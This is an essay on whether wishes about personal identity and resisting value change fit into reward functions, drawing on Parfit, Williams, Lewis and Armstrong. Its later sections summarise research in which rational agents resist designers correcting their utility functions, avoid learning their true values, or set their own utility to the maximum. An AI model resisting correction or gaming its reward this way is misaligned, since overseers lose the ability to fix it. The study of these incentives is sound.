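# Personal identity, autonomy and the wish not to be changed: can preferences about one's own future values be written as a reward function?

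## The question and the terms it needs

People have preferences about themselves as well as about the world. Most want to go on being the person they are. They dislike being forced or tricked into a new outlook, and they have views about which values they would like to hold in ten years' time. Philosophers discuss these wishes under the headings of personal identity, autonomy and preference change. Decision theorists, economists and computer scientists have a standard way to write down what somebody wants. They assign a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the person wants more, and look for the course of action with the highest expected number. This method can easily handle a preference for tea over coffee. It is much less clear whether it can handle the wish not to be changed, and the answer depends partly on what counts as handling it.

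### A choice that changes the chooser

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes a person deciding whether to adopt a child. They have a close group of friends and spend much of their free time helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults. They prefer this life to life as a parent, which would leave far less time for either. They also know that if they adopted, they would come to love the child and would then prefer to spend most of their time on the child's happiness. According to decision theory, people should choose what they most prefer, but this person now prefers not to adopt and, if they adopted, would come to prefer being a parent.

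Pettigrew (2018) reports in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that he has himself struggled with this decision for over a decade, and that he has watched some friends become parents and begin to rank time with their child above time with their friends. His 2021 article of the same title, written for general readers on Open for Debate, adds the example of emigration. People who move to a new country tend to take on values closer to those of the society around them.

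Writers on the subject use its terms loosely. Pettigrew treats preferences, values, desires and wants as interchangeable, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies how machines might learn what people want, admits to switching between "preferences, values, morals, rewards, and utilities". Some of these words need separate meanings. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one thing above another, whether or not the person acts on it. A person's *values* are the more lasting part of what they prefer and care about. Their *current* values are those they hold when they choose, and their *later* values are those they hold afterwards.

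A *first-order preference* is about the world rather than about anyone's preferences, such as preferring an evening at the club to an evening at a child's bedside. A *meta-preference* is about preferences or values. In another version of the adoption case, from the 2018 book, the person still ranks child-free life above parenthood but wishes they ranked parenthood higher. A preference can also be about a meta-preference, which makes a third level. Pettigrew imagines someone who wishes they valued Handel above a television talent show but hates the snobbery in that wish. He finds anything above the third level a little far-fetched.

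One more version separates where a person ends up from how they got there. A government secretly uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant person adopt. The person gives in and comes to love the child. In Pettigrew's telling, the parent later learns of the methods and says they are happy that the government used them. Suppose instead that the methods stay secret, and compare this parent with another who adopted after free reflection. Their *end states*, meaning how things stand at the end with no record of how they came about, could match in every detail that either parent can see, even though their *histories*, the whole sequences of states and actions, differ. Anyone who minds this difference has a preference over histories, which a score based only on end states cannot capture.

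### Utility functions and reward functions

A *utility function* assigns numbers to possibilities, with higher numbers for those more preferred. Pettigrew compares utilities with temperatures, which can be given in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility and adding one describes the same person equally well. We can therefore say that the gap between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others, but not that somebody values parenthood four times as much as free evenings. When the outcome of an act is uncertain, the act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

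A *reward function* spreads the scoring over time. It gives a number to each step of a history, and the aim is to make the expected total as large as possible. The basic ingredients appear in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, among many other places:

- a set of states *s*, the ways things can stand at a given moment;
- a set of actions *a* open to whoever is choosing;
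- transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the number for that one step.

A history then runs *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂ and so on. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy is the one that maximises

E[ R(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + R(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + R(*s*₂, *a*₂, *s*₃) + … ],

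where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward of this kind is a *Markov reward*, because it depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, and that restriction has costs of its own.

The adoption case fits this frame with some invented numbers. Suppose an application to adopt succeeds with probability 0.7, the application itself earns nothing either way, and ten years follow, each counted as one step. By the person's current values, a year as a parent earns 3 and a child-free year earns 5. By the values of the parent they might become, those years earn 8 and 2. Applying then scores 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 = 36 by current values, and the other totals are calculated the same way.

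| | Scored by current values | Scored by later values |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to adopt | 36 | 62 |
| Do not apply | 50 | 20 |

Both columns use the same states, actions and probabilities but lead to opposite choices, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either column.

The definition of a reward function does not rule out preferences about one's own later values, because a state can include facts about a person's mind. "Parent who prefers parenthood" and "parent who regrets it" can be two different states. A reward function can therefore score a change of values directly, for example by subtracting 20 at any step where the person's values shift. Someone still has to find the right number and decide what counts as a shift.

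### Preferences that fit badly

Armstrong listed preferences that are hard to treat this way in a short post, "Preferences over non-rewards", dated 3 November 2017 in the archive of GreaterWrong (2017), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. He was asking how a machine could work out what a person wants by watching them. His model, summarised in *Reward learning summary*, treats a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p, the planner, is a method that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner also captures the person's irrationality. A pair is compatible with a person if p(R) equals the policy the person actually follows. Someone who keeps eating cake might have an R that favours cake and a p that pursues it efficiently, or an R that favours health and a p that includes weakness of will. We can't tell which from behaviour alone.

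Preferences about one's own beliefs and preferences come first on the list. Armstrong imagines a religious believer who wants to go on believing always and shies away from certain sceptical arguments, but is sure that their deity would protect them from doubt if they ever looked into those arguments. This person would give very different answers if asked whether they want to doubt their deity and whether they want to learn the truth. A sceptic would consider the two questions equivalent, so it is hard to say what R should be.

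Personal identity comes up later in the list. Armstrong would like to stay alive, happy and curious, and to have interesting experiences. This is partly a preference about his future preferences, but he also wants all this to happen *to him*. Even his altruistic wishes include a weaker form of this condition, since he wants good experiences to happen to someone and not merely to occur. Under the heading "You're not the boss of me!" he adds that people judge a situation by how it came about, and resent being forced or manipulated into it far more than reaching the same situation by "natural" means.

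Some of the remaining entries are less closely related to the wish not to be changed. People react more to whether things are getting better or worse than to how good they are. They enjoy feeling in danger on a roller coaster they believe is perfectly safe. They hold some values, such as purity or loyalty, that made most sense in circumstances that have largely disappeared. Armstrong considers whether group loyalty might be a problem for the model and mostly dismisses that concern, because once one has identified the desire to belong to the group, much of the rest is a means to that end.

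A believer who avoids evidence is easy to call irrational, and Armstrong later looked for examples that nobody would describe that way. In *Mysteries, identity, and preferences over non-rewards* he points out that people watching a murder mystery would rather not know the killer's name at the start, and that far fewer people watch old matches whose results they know than live ones. The obvious reply is that these people enjoy finding out, so R can reward the enjoyment without referring to knowledge. Armstrong rejects this in his own case, because he thinks some of his preferences do not reduce to enjoyment. He also argues that even if one accepts the reply, it solves only part of the problem, because whoever tries to maximise the enjoyment still has to control what the person knows.

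The list is informal and contains no proof, and Armstrong ends by saying that he does not know how much more complicated the format would have to become. The entries fit the format badly for different reasons. Caring about improvement is probably the mildest case, since R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) takes both the earlier and the later state as inputs and can score the difference between them. The believer's wish can be expressed if states include beliefs, but the resulting function would reward anyone who kept the sceptical arguments from the believer. The wish that good things happen to *me* requires a rule for identifying me in a later state. Resentment of force requires some record of the past, or at least a way to recognise force at the step where it happens. Armstrong doubts that people's own standards here are consistent, because in his experience far too many people think they are immune to advertising.

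Despite the problems with his earlier model, Armstrong kept trying to represent preferences numerically. By September 2019, when the Future of Life Institute released the podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he had a research agenda for building a utility function from a person's preferences. According to a reader's summary in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, the plan was to collect a person's many partial preferences, sort them by meta-level, and combine them from the top down into a utility function over whole histories of the world. The plan thus covered meta-preferences and histories, which his earlier model handled worst.

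### Three meanings of "captured"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies agents which learn to maximise reward. Its *reward hypothesis*, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". It depends just as much on what one means by "well thought of". The claim that a reward function captures a wish may be about representation, explanation or guidance, and establishing one of these does not establish the others.

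*Representation* is the weakest claim, that some function ranks the possibilities as the person ranks them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) read the hypothesis this way in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and on that reading resentment of manipulation poses no special problem. Suppose a person gives utility 10 to a history in which they freely adopt a child, 6 to one in which they stay child-free, and 2 to one in which they adopt under covert pressure. Let the reward for each step be the utility of the history including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. The rewards along any history then add up to its utility (counting from zero at the start), which preserves the ranking. Bowling and colleagues show that this works for any preferences that meet the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of those axioms is completeness, so a person who can neither rank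 two of these lives nor call them equally good has no such function. Even when the axioms hold, the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, and a Markov reward needs a further condition.

*Explanation* also requires the rewards to follow what the person actually cares about. A reward function can easily represent behaviour without doing this. For example, if it gives +1 whenever someone does what they would have done anyway and 0 otherwise, their conduct is optimal whether they refuse to adopt out of love for their friends or out of dread of change.

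An old disagreement among decision theorists about what utility is bears on this question. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two views. On one, a utility function is defined from a person's preferences, and on the other, it is a quantity that those preferences help one to discover. She separately asks whether utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way to describe a pattern of preference. Pettigrew faces a version of the issue in an objection that he credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss. The objection is that changing values create no special problem, because a person's present utilities already encode everything they value now, including how much consideration they want to give to their values at other times. Pettigrew grants that this would be right if utilities merely summarised preferences. But he holds that utilities are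 real attitudes from which preferences arise, and on that view the person still has to work out how their values at different times should bear on the choice. The objection does provide a way to represent the person's preferences, but it depends on the person having already made up their mind, which someone who has spent ten years failing to decide about adoption has not done.

*Guidance* is the practical claim that somebody could learn the function and maximise it, with results that the person accepts. This is the sense that matters to engineers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback, so that it captures the user's intentions, and then training an AI system to maximise it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach to aligning AI with what people want treats human values as preferences,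 under the name of "reward" or "utility".

None of these works sorts the claims under these three names. The nearest precedent is a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, which Buchak (2009) reviews in *Decision Theory and Rationality*. Bermúdez argues that decision theory has three jobs, namely guiding action, assessing choices, and explaining or predicting them, and that no single way of interpreting the theory can do even two of them at once. In one of his examples, a surgeon whose patient is a murderer gives different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", though both describe the same event. Explaining what the surgeon does requires treating the two descriptions separately, while assessing whether the surgeon chooses well arguably requires treating them as one. Buchak finds this part of the argument mostly convincing, but she resists his further conclusion that,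 because the jobs depend on one another, the theory can do none of them.

Guidance has the same difficulty in the adoption case. A function that rewards contentment might describe most of a person's past choices well, but a government that maximised it would have good reason to press them covertly into parenthood, since the parent ends up glad. Whether the person "accepts" that result depends on when they are asked, because they would refuse it while child-free but endorse it as a parent. Guidance therefore depends on the answer to the case's original question of whose preferences count.

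## Personal identity: what people want to preserve when they want to stay themselves

Armstrong's wish that good things happen *to him* can be part of a reward function only if the function specifies which person in each later state is him. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes a later person the same as an earlier one, partly because people mean different things by "the same".

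*Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two mugs can match in every detail and still be two mugs, while a mug that loses its handle is still the same mug. People can also change while staying numerically the same. In 1848 an iron rod shot through the skull of Phineas Gage, a mild-mannered and responsible man of 25, and he became impulsive and foul-tempered. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", as Strohminger and Nichols (2014) recount in *The essential moral self*. Presumably they meant that he had lost his old character, not that Gage had died and a stranger had taken over his body. Someone who wants to stay the same person may likewise mean only that they want to keep their character.

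A life can also form one story even when the person living it changes completely. *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) gives the examples of Malcolm X, who went from petty crime to leading a movement for black Americans' freedom, and Saul, who persecuted Christians before he became an apostle. In both cases the earlier life helps to explain why the later man cared about what he did, and both men described their lives this way. A person who wants this kind of unity can welcome large changes, as long as they develop from what came before. The parent whom a government secretly pressed into adopting is numerically the same person as before, but the story they tell about how they came to love the child leaves out the main cause.

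### The argument from division

Most recent philosophical accounts of numerical identity rely on psychological links between earlier and later times. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, distinguishes two such relations. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having a trait. It comes in degrees and usually fades over time. *Psychological continuity* requires only an overlapping chain of these links. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being eight may be hardly connected to the child she was, but she is continuous with her because she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being eight.

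Parfit's best-known argument uses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins. Suppose surgeons move a patient's brain into another body, and the person who wakes up has the patient's character and apparent memories. Most people would agree that the patient has survived. People have also survived with half their brain destroyed, so the patient should survive if surgeons transplant one half and destroy the other. Now suppose the two halves are exactly similar and surgeons transplant each into a different body.

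Three outcomes seem possible, and each has a problem. If the patient does not survive, adding a second successful transplant to the first has killed them. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. If the patient is one of the two resulting people, nothing determines which one. If the patient is both, one person is two people, who could live at opposite ends of the earth and not recognise each other if they met.

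Parfit's solution is to drop the question of who is identical with whom. The patient's relation to each resulting person contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and the only difference is that it holds twice. He compares a patient who regards division as death to someone who regards taking a drug that would double their years of life as death. Identity is one-to-one and all or nothing, but the relations that matter can hold between one person and several later people, and most of them come in degrees.

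A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare identifies the premise the argument depends on most, which is that having more of "you" around can't turn survival into non-survival. Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, which Barrette discusses, makes identity depend on rivals. Roughly, a later person is me if they continue me closely enough and nobody else does so as well or better. Parfit also speaks of "the same person" only when there is no rival, but he denies that a rival can affect whether I have what I wanted from survival. This seems right about fear of death. It is less clear for other wishes, because two people who both remember marrying the same spouse have a practical problem that one person would not. Someone could also simply prefer to be the only person with their past, without being confused about anything.

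The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the idea that identity is what matters in survival. On his view, as Parfit describes it in a reply, two people existed all along. They shared their life up to the operation, and we count them as one until they separate. This avoids making one person identical with two, but it means that "me" in the question "what will happen to me?" refers to two people when asked before the operation.

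### The same operation described twice

*The Self and the Future* (Bernard Williams, 1970), published a year before Parfit's paper, describes a case that makes it harder to treat survival as a matter of degree. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that copies the information in each brain into the other, so that A's body ends up with B's memories and character, and B's body with A's. The experimenter first tells them that one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each of them to choose selfishly which should get which. If A asks for the money to go to B's body and the experimenter does the opposite, the person in B's body will complain that this is not what he chose. The natural conclusion is that A and B have swapped bodies and that people should identify with their memories and character.

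Williams then describes A's half of the procedure differently. Someone tells me that I will be tortured tomorrow. Before it happens, I will lose my memories and receive false ones that happen to match another person's past. None of this would reassure me, since I can imagine being in pain after an accident that has destroyed my memory, or while convinced that I am George IV.

To find where the two descriptions separate, Williams breaks the procedure into six versions, each of which ends with the torture of A's body:

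1. A loses all memory.
2. A's character changes as well.
3. A also acquires invented memories.
4. The new memories and character match those of a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, which is left as it was.
6. B's brain also receives A's memories and character.

A clearly has reason to fear the first version, and no later step seems to remove that reason. The last step only adds something that happens to B, so it changes nothing in A's body. Yet the sixth version is the original experiment, in which A was supposed to have moved safely to B's body.

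One could reply that the middle versions are borderline cases, in which there is no fact about whether the victim is A. Williams argues that A can do nothing with this information. If I learn that one of five people will be hurt, my fear can be correspondingly weaker because it either will or won't be me, but in a borderline case nothing further will settle the matter. I can't prepare for "ambivalent pain". Williams finds it even stranger to settle the question by convention. Lawyers can decide who owns a piece of property after a complicated series of changes, but my fear can't sensibly depend on a decision about what to call someone.

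Parfit accepts this kind of decision. He proposes that after a marked change of character a person might say "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self", and holds that the choice between "I" and "an earlier self" is up to the speaker. In a footnote, he replies to Williams that the belief in an all-or-nothing answer is natural but has causes that we can explain, including the way people misinterpret memory and anticipation. This reply is only a sketch, and it leaves open what A should feel. Williams ends up unsure which option A should choose.

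His case is strongest for pain, which depends very little on what the sufferer believes or values. He points out that other fears do depend on beliefs and values. Someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountain top if they will lose the phobia before they get there. He also notes that many people are appalled by the prospect of "contented madness", even though they would be content once mad. The wish to stay oneself thus includes both a fear of what will happen to one's future self and a separate horror of becoming a certain kind of person.

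### Happening to me and happening to someone

A preference about "me" includes something that no description of the world supplies. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library without learning that he is the man in the biography or where in the library he is.

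Desires have the same feature. Lewis extends the story so that a second amnesiac is lost in the Widener library, and Lingens knows that he is one of the two. The Stanford amnesiac must go down to get out, and the Widener amnesiac must go up. If both go down, only the Stanford amnesiac gets out. Lingens wants to be the one who gets out, so he can't simply like or dislike that world as a whole. Someone who wanted only for at least one amnesiac to get out would be satisfied whichever of the two he was.

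Lewis's solution is to attach utilities to *centred worlds*, which are pairs of a world and an individual in it. He observes that the rest of decision theory then works as before. According to Ninan's *Self-Location and Other-Location*, Robert Stalnaker, who had developed the main rival account using worlds without centres, later accepted a modified version of centred worlds.

We can write the difference as two reward functions. Let *u*ᵢ(*s′*) be how well person *i* fares in state *s′*. A wish for good things to happen to people in general could be

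R(*s′*) = *u*₁(*s′*) + *u*₂(*s′*) + … + *u*ₙ(*s′*),

and a wish for them to happen to me would be

R(*s′*) = *u*ₘ(*s′*), where *m* = me(*s′*).

If two otherwise similar people exchange fortunes, the first total stays the same, but the second may change a lot. The second function needs a rule, me(*s′*), that picks out one person in every state. The rule can't always do this from the state alone, since two people who are now exactly alike may have had different pasts. One fix is to add a marker to the state that shows which person is me, and a rule for moving it at each step. Lewis's centres show where the marker starts, but moving it forward requires a theory of personal identity.

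The function also needs a value for states in which I no longer exist. Turner raises a related objection to Lewis in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Turner's belief that there is not world peace ought to count as true even of some worlds that do not contain Turner, but it can't on Lewis's account, which treats believing something as ascribing a property to oneself. Similarly, me(*s′*) can't score a parent's wish for their child to flourish after the parent's death, so a realistic reward function would combine terms about me with terms about the world.

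### Testing the rule

Suppose each person who results from Parfit's operation lives for ten years at a welfare of 5 a year, or 50 in total. The table gives the patient's score under four possible rules.

| Who counts as me after division | Both halves survive | Surgeons destroy the right half |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, if there are two candidates | 0 | 50 |
| The person with the left half | 50 | 50 |
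| Both, added together | 100 | 50 |
| Both, averaged | 50 | 50 |

Anyone maximising the first rule's score would pay to have half of the patient's brain destroyed, to prevent what Parfit calls a "double success". The second rule avoids this but gives no weight to the other person, who remembers the same life and had the same hopes for it. Adding the two scores fits Parfit's comparison with the drug, but it lets people raise their score without limit by copying themselves. Averaging rewards killing the person who fares worse when the two lives differ. If one person fares at 7 and the other at 3, killing the second raises the average from 5 to 7.

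Division is imaginary, so one could reasonably choose any of these rules, but gradual change is much harder to set aside. Suppose someone has twenty commitments, such as to a religion, a town and a political party, and replaces one each year. They share nineteen commitments with the person they were the year before, but after twenty years none of the originals remains. If the marker follows psychological continuity, it stays on the same person throughout, and the total replacement of their values incurs no penalty. A rule that tracks *me* in this sense doesn't express any wish to keep my values.

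We could instead require the later person to share at least half of my present commitments. I would then survive for ten years and cease to exist in the eleventh, which makes one small change as serious as death. The rule also gives different answers at different times. The person at year ten counts as me and would count the person at year twenty as the same person, but by my present commitments the person at year twenty isn't me.

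Nozick's theory measures closeness by what the person cares about, which is attractive here because it allows a devout person and a patriot to care about different continuities. But Barrette argues that it counts too many changes as survival. He imagines a Jewish man during the Holocaust who can save his family only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. The man can't lie convincingly, so he makes himself into a real Nazi. Nozick's view seems to imply that he survives the change, since the new man can use his new values to work out who he has been. Barrette proposes instead that a radical change preserves the person to the extent that the change is valuable. To build a reward function this way, designers would have to judge which changes are good before they could determine whose good it should count.

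### Weighting by connectedness

Parfit's claim that what matters in survival comes in degrees suggests replacing the all-or-nothing marker with *c*ₜ, the share of my present commitments that the person in year *t* still has. The score for that year is then *c*ₜ × *u*ₜ. Parfit doesn't propose this formula, but it is a natural way to put his claim into numbers.

In the example of the twenty commitments, *c*ₜ falls by 0.05 a year and adds up to 9.5 over twenty years. If the changing life has a welfare of 5 a year, its score is 9.5 × 5 = 47.5, compared with 100 for an unweighted sum. A more rigid life, in which the person keeps every commitment but has a welfare of only 3 a year, scores 60 with or without the weights. The rigid life therefore ranks above the changing one under the weighted rule but below it under the unweighted rule. For someone who dreads losing their commitments, the weighted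 ranking may be right.

But the answer is the same for someone who has spent years trying to lose them. Parfit makes a similar point with an imaginary case in which two people fuse into one. One hates red hair and votes Labour, the other loves red hair and votes Conservative, and the fused person is a floating voter with no opinion about red hair. Parfit thinks only "the very self-satisfied" would call such changes death, since many people welcome treatments that alter their character or desires.

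The rule has a worse fault when the future includes suffering. Suppose the changing person will be tortured in year 16, which brings that year's welfare to −100. Because *c*ₜ is 0.2 by then, the torture counts as −20. If somebody erases the person's remaining commitments just beforehand, it counts as 0. The erasure loses only 1.5 points from the last four years, so the rule recommends it. Williams thought that losing one's memory and character would be a second reason for horror, but under this rule the loss stops the torture from counting. The rule also gives the same score to a torture that counts as −20 because of weak connectedness and a one-in-five chance of being tortured tomorrow. Williams argued, in discussing borderline cases, that these are different things to face.

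One could repair the rule by counting pain in full wherever there is psychological continuity and weighting only the parts of welfare that depend on a person's values. This fits Williams's contrast between torture and the fear of heights, but it does not solve the problem of division or settle whether weak connection is a good reason to care less. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) accepts that people's care for their future selves depends on how connected they feel to them, and she counts two selves as distinct if the person's core principles have changed. She still holds that the later self has an equal claim to pursue their own principles. In her example, a young athlete training for a professional career should also get a general education, in case the adult wants a different life. A rule that gave this adult a weight near zero would never recommend that education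 for the adult's sake.

### Which traits people treat as essential

Counting commitments equally was a simplification, and psychologists have asked which changes people think matter most. In their first study, Strohminger and Nichols gave each of 148 American participants one of five versions of a story about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. Participants rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories of his life or his desires, and 4.8, slightly on the "disagree" side, when he lost his moral conscience.

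In the second study, 209 Americans considered hypothetical pills that permanently remove one trait and change nothing else. They rated how much a person would change after losing each of 62 traits, from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8%, desires and preferences 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. Knowing how to ride a bicycle and remembering one's commute had the lowest ratings.

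These results count against any measure of connectedness that gives most of the weight to memory. They are weaker evidence about numerical identity, which is what the researchers set out to study. A participant who rates someone as "completely different now" may mean what Gage's friends meant. The questions were also about Jim or an unspecified person, never about the participant, so they can't detect the reversal Williams noticed. His thought experiment favoured memory and character when he told it about other people, and the body when he told it about himself.

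The ratings for single traits matter even more for the wish not to be changed. Participants saw almost as much change in a person who stopped being a jerk (64.0%) as in one who lost empathy for the suffering of others (64.3%), although most people would welcome the first change and dread the second. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later research, similarly reports that moral change in either direction disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. The effect was weaker, and sometimes absent, in people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits within the normal range, so a single set of weights wouldn't suit everyone.

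People treat improvement and decline differently in some respects. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) review evidence that people across cultures see the "true self" as good and moral, both in themselves and in others. On this view, someone who becomes kinder may seem to be turning into who they really were. Strohminger and Nichols also cite findings that whether people attribute a moral change to the true self depends on their own moral beliefs. Two observers with different morals could therefore disagree about whether a conversion brought out the convert's true self or took them away from it.

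Choices about one's own traits come closer to preferences than judgements about Jim do. Strohminger and Nichols cite Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), who found that people are reluctant to take drugs that enhance traits they consider fundamental to the self, above all empathy and kindness. A reward for good character would favour taking the drug, whereas a reward weighted by connectedness would count some of the improvement as a loss. The reluctance fits the second reward better, although people may turn down such a drug for reasons unrelated to identity.

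## Why people resist changes to their values

Someone could accept all of Parfit's arguments about identity, stop caring whether a later person is really them, and still have a practical reason to refuse a change of values. A later person without their current values will do less to help the things they care about now.

### The instrumental argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. I judge possible futures by the values I hold now.
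2. A later self with different values will act on those values.
3. Those actions will do less for what I value now than my own actions would have done.
4. By my current values, then, the change makes the future worse, which gives me a reason to refuse it.

People can have an *instrumental* reason to resist changes to their values, because those values are a means to results in the world. They needn't be fond of their values, believe they are correct or have any meta-preference about them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued on these grounds that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals.

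Someone who gives most of their income to people in need might, by their current values, score a life of giving at 10 and a life of comfort at 2. If a pill made them love comfort and lose interest in strangers, they would score a life of comfort at 12 by their new values.

| | Life that follows | Scored by current values | Scored by the values held while living it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | Giving | 10 | 10 |
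| Take the pill | Comfort | 2 | 12 |

The giver should refuse the pill if we judge by their current values, since refusing scores 10 and taking it scores 2. If we judge instead by how satisfied they will be with the life they end up leading, taking the pill wins by 12 to 10. This second comparison is less reliable because the 12 and the 10 come from two different utility functions, each with its own arbitrary units. If we halve all the scores from the later utility function, comfort scores 6 and the giver should refuse. Anyone who wants to choose by later satisfaction has to find a common scale first.

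Step 3 depends heavily on circumstances. Suppose the giver can first put most of their money into a trust that will keep making the same donations whatever they later want. Life after the pill is then worth nearly as much, by their current values, as a life of giving, and a small payment would make taking the pill the better choice. A giver who is still strongly averse to taking it must have a reason that isn't instrumental.

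### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn the argument into a theorem and also show where it fails. An agent here is anything that chooses actions. At each step their agents pick both an act in the world and the utility function they will use from the next step onwards. Let *h*ₜ be the history up to and including step *t*, *u*ₜ the utility function the agent has at that step, and γ the discount factor. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the function it will have by then:

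*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*ₜ) + γ *u*ₜ₊₂(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ² *u*ₜ₊₃(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …

*Ignorant* and *realistic* agents both use today's function throughout:

*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + γ *u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ² *u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …

The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep following its current plan whatever changes it makes to itself, while the realistic agent predicts that it will do whatever its later utility function favours. All three agents respond differently to the pill.

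| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Refuse the pill | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later values | Its plan to live in comfort | 10 | 12 |
| Ignorant | Current values | Current values | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Current values | Later values | 10 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent would not stop at a love of comfort if a stronger pill were available. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best choice is to adopt a utility function that gives the top score to every possible history. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command fixing its own utility at the maximum. After that it has no reason to play well. (All their utility functions run from 0 to 1, so they get a common scale by stipulation.)

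The ignorant agent is indifferent to the pill because it expects to keep giving after taking it. It might therefore take the pill by accident, without any wish to change. People probably make the same mistake, for example when they accept a job in an industry they dislike and assume the work won't change their outlook.

The realistic agent refuses to switch to a utility function that would later lead it to act worse by the original one. It foresees the worse act and counts it in full, so not switching scores higher. Applying this argument step by step, Everitt and colleagues show that every later version of the agent acts optimally by the original function, at least along the path it actually follows. Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) by letting his agent modify itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and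 find that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

The realistic agent's utility function depends only on what happens in the world and contains no penalty for changing. A reward function can therefore produce steady resistance to new values without including a term for values, so it may be unnecessary to subtract points whenever someone's values shift. Everitt and colleagues add that such a penalty could do harm, since some modifications are useful, such as one that lets an agent think faster while behaving in much the same way, and it may be hard to exempt only those.

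This resistance is just as strong when the original values are bad. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. An agent designed to learn its values over time has an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning them. A cruel person who reasoned this way would refuse to become kind. The model also makes self-modification easier than it is for real people, because its agents can change themselves in any way at any time and know what each change will do.

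### Paying for the change

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives an example of an agent that would rather not find out what it ought to value. The agent gives equal weight to two views, that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask beforehand which view is correct. If it asks, it will follow the answer, so it expects one cake or three deaths with equal probability. Its current values put these outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5 for certain, so it chooses not to ask.

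If the agent instead scores each outcome by the values it would hold at that point, asking is worth 2, the average of 1 and 3, so it asks. But if it already knows the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it goes back to avoiding the question. Scoring by later values removes one motive for resisting change but creates another, which is to steer towards the values that are easiest to satisfy.

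Armstrong's solution is to compensate the agent. Let *u* be its current utility function and *v* its later one. Before the change it maximises *u*. When the change comes, its utility becomes

*U* = *v* − E(*v* | *u*→*v*) + E(*u* | *u*→*u*) + *C*.

The first expectation is the score the agent expects under the new function if the change goes through. The second is the score it would have expected under the old function if something had blocked the change. *C* is a constant left over from earlier changes.

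For the giver, leaving out *C*, a life of comfort after the pill scores 12 − 12 + 10 = 10, the same as refusing, so the giver gains nothing by taking the pill or by avoiding it. The correction stays fixed after the change, so the person then ranks their options as any lover of comfort would. The correction also deals with the problem of units, because doubling the later scores gives 24 − 24 + 10, which is still 10.

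Armstrong proves that before the change, the indifferent agent behaves as if its values will never change, so it fails to plan for the change. Suppose the giver is due to take the pill next week, and can donate either £500 today or £800 next month. They will wait to give the £800, and by then they will no longer want to give anything. Armstrong also notes that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. He wants the indifference to apply only to changes that the agent's program classifies as legitimate, which requires a separate account of which changes those are.

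The hedonistic, realistic and indifferent agents can all foresee exactly what the pill will do, and all of them maximise their scores. The hedonistic agent takes it, the realistic agent refuses it and the indifferent agent doesn't mind either way, so intelligence and maximisation are not enough to produce resistance. The realistic agent resists because it scores the future by its current values, without compensation for changing them, and someone could reject that way of scoring without miscalculating.

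### Changing a preference in order to satisfy it

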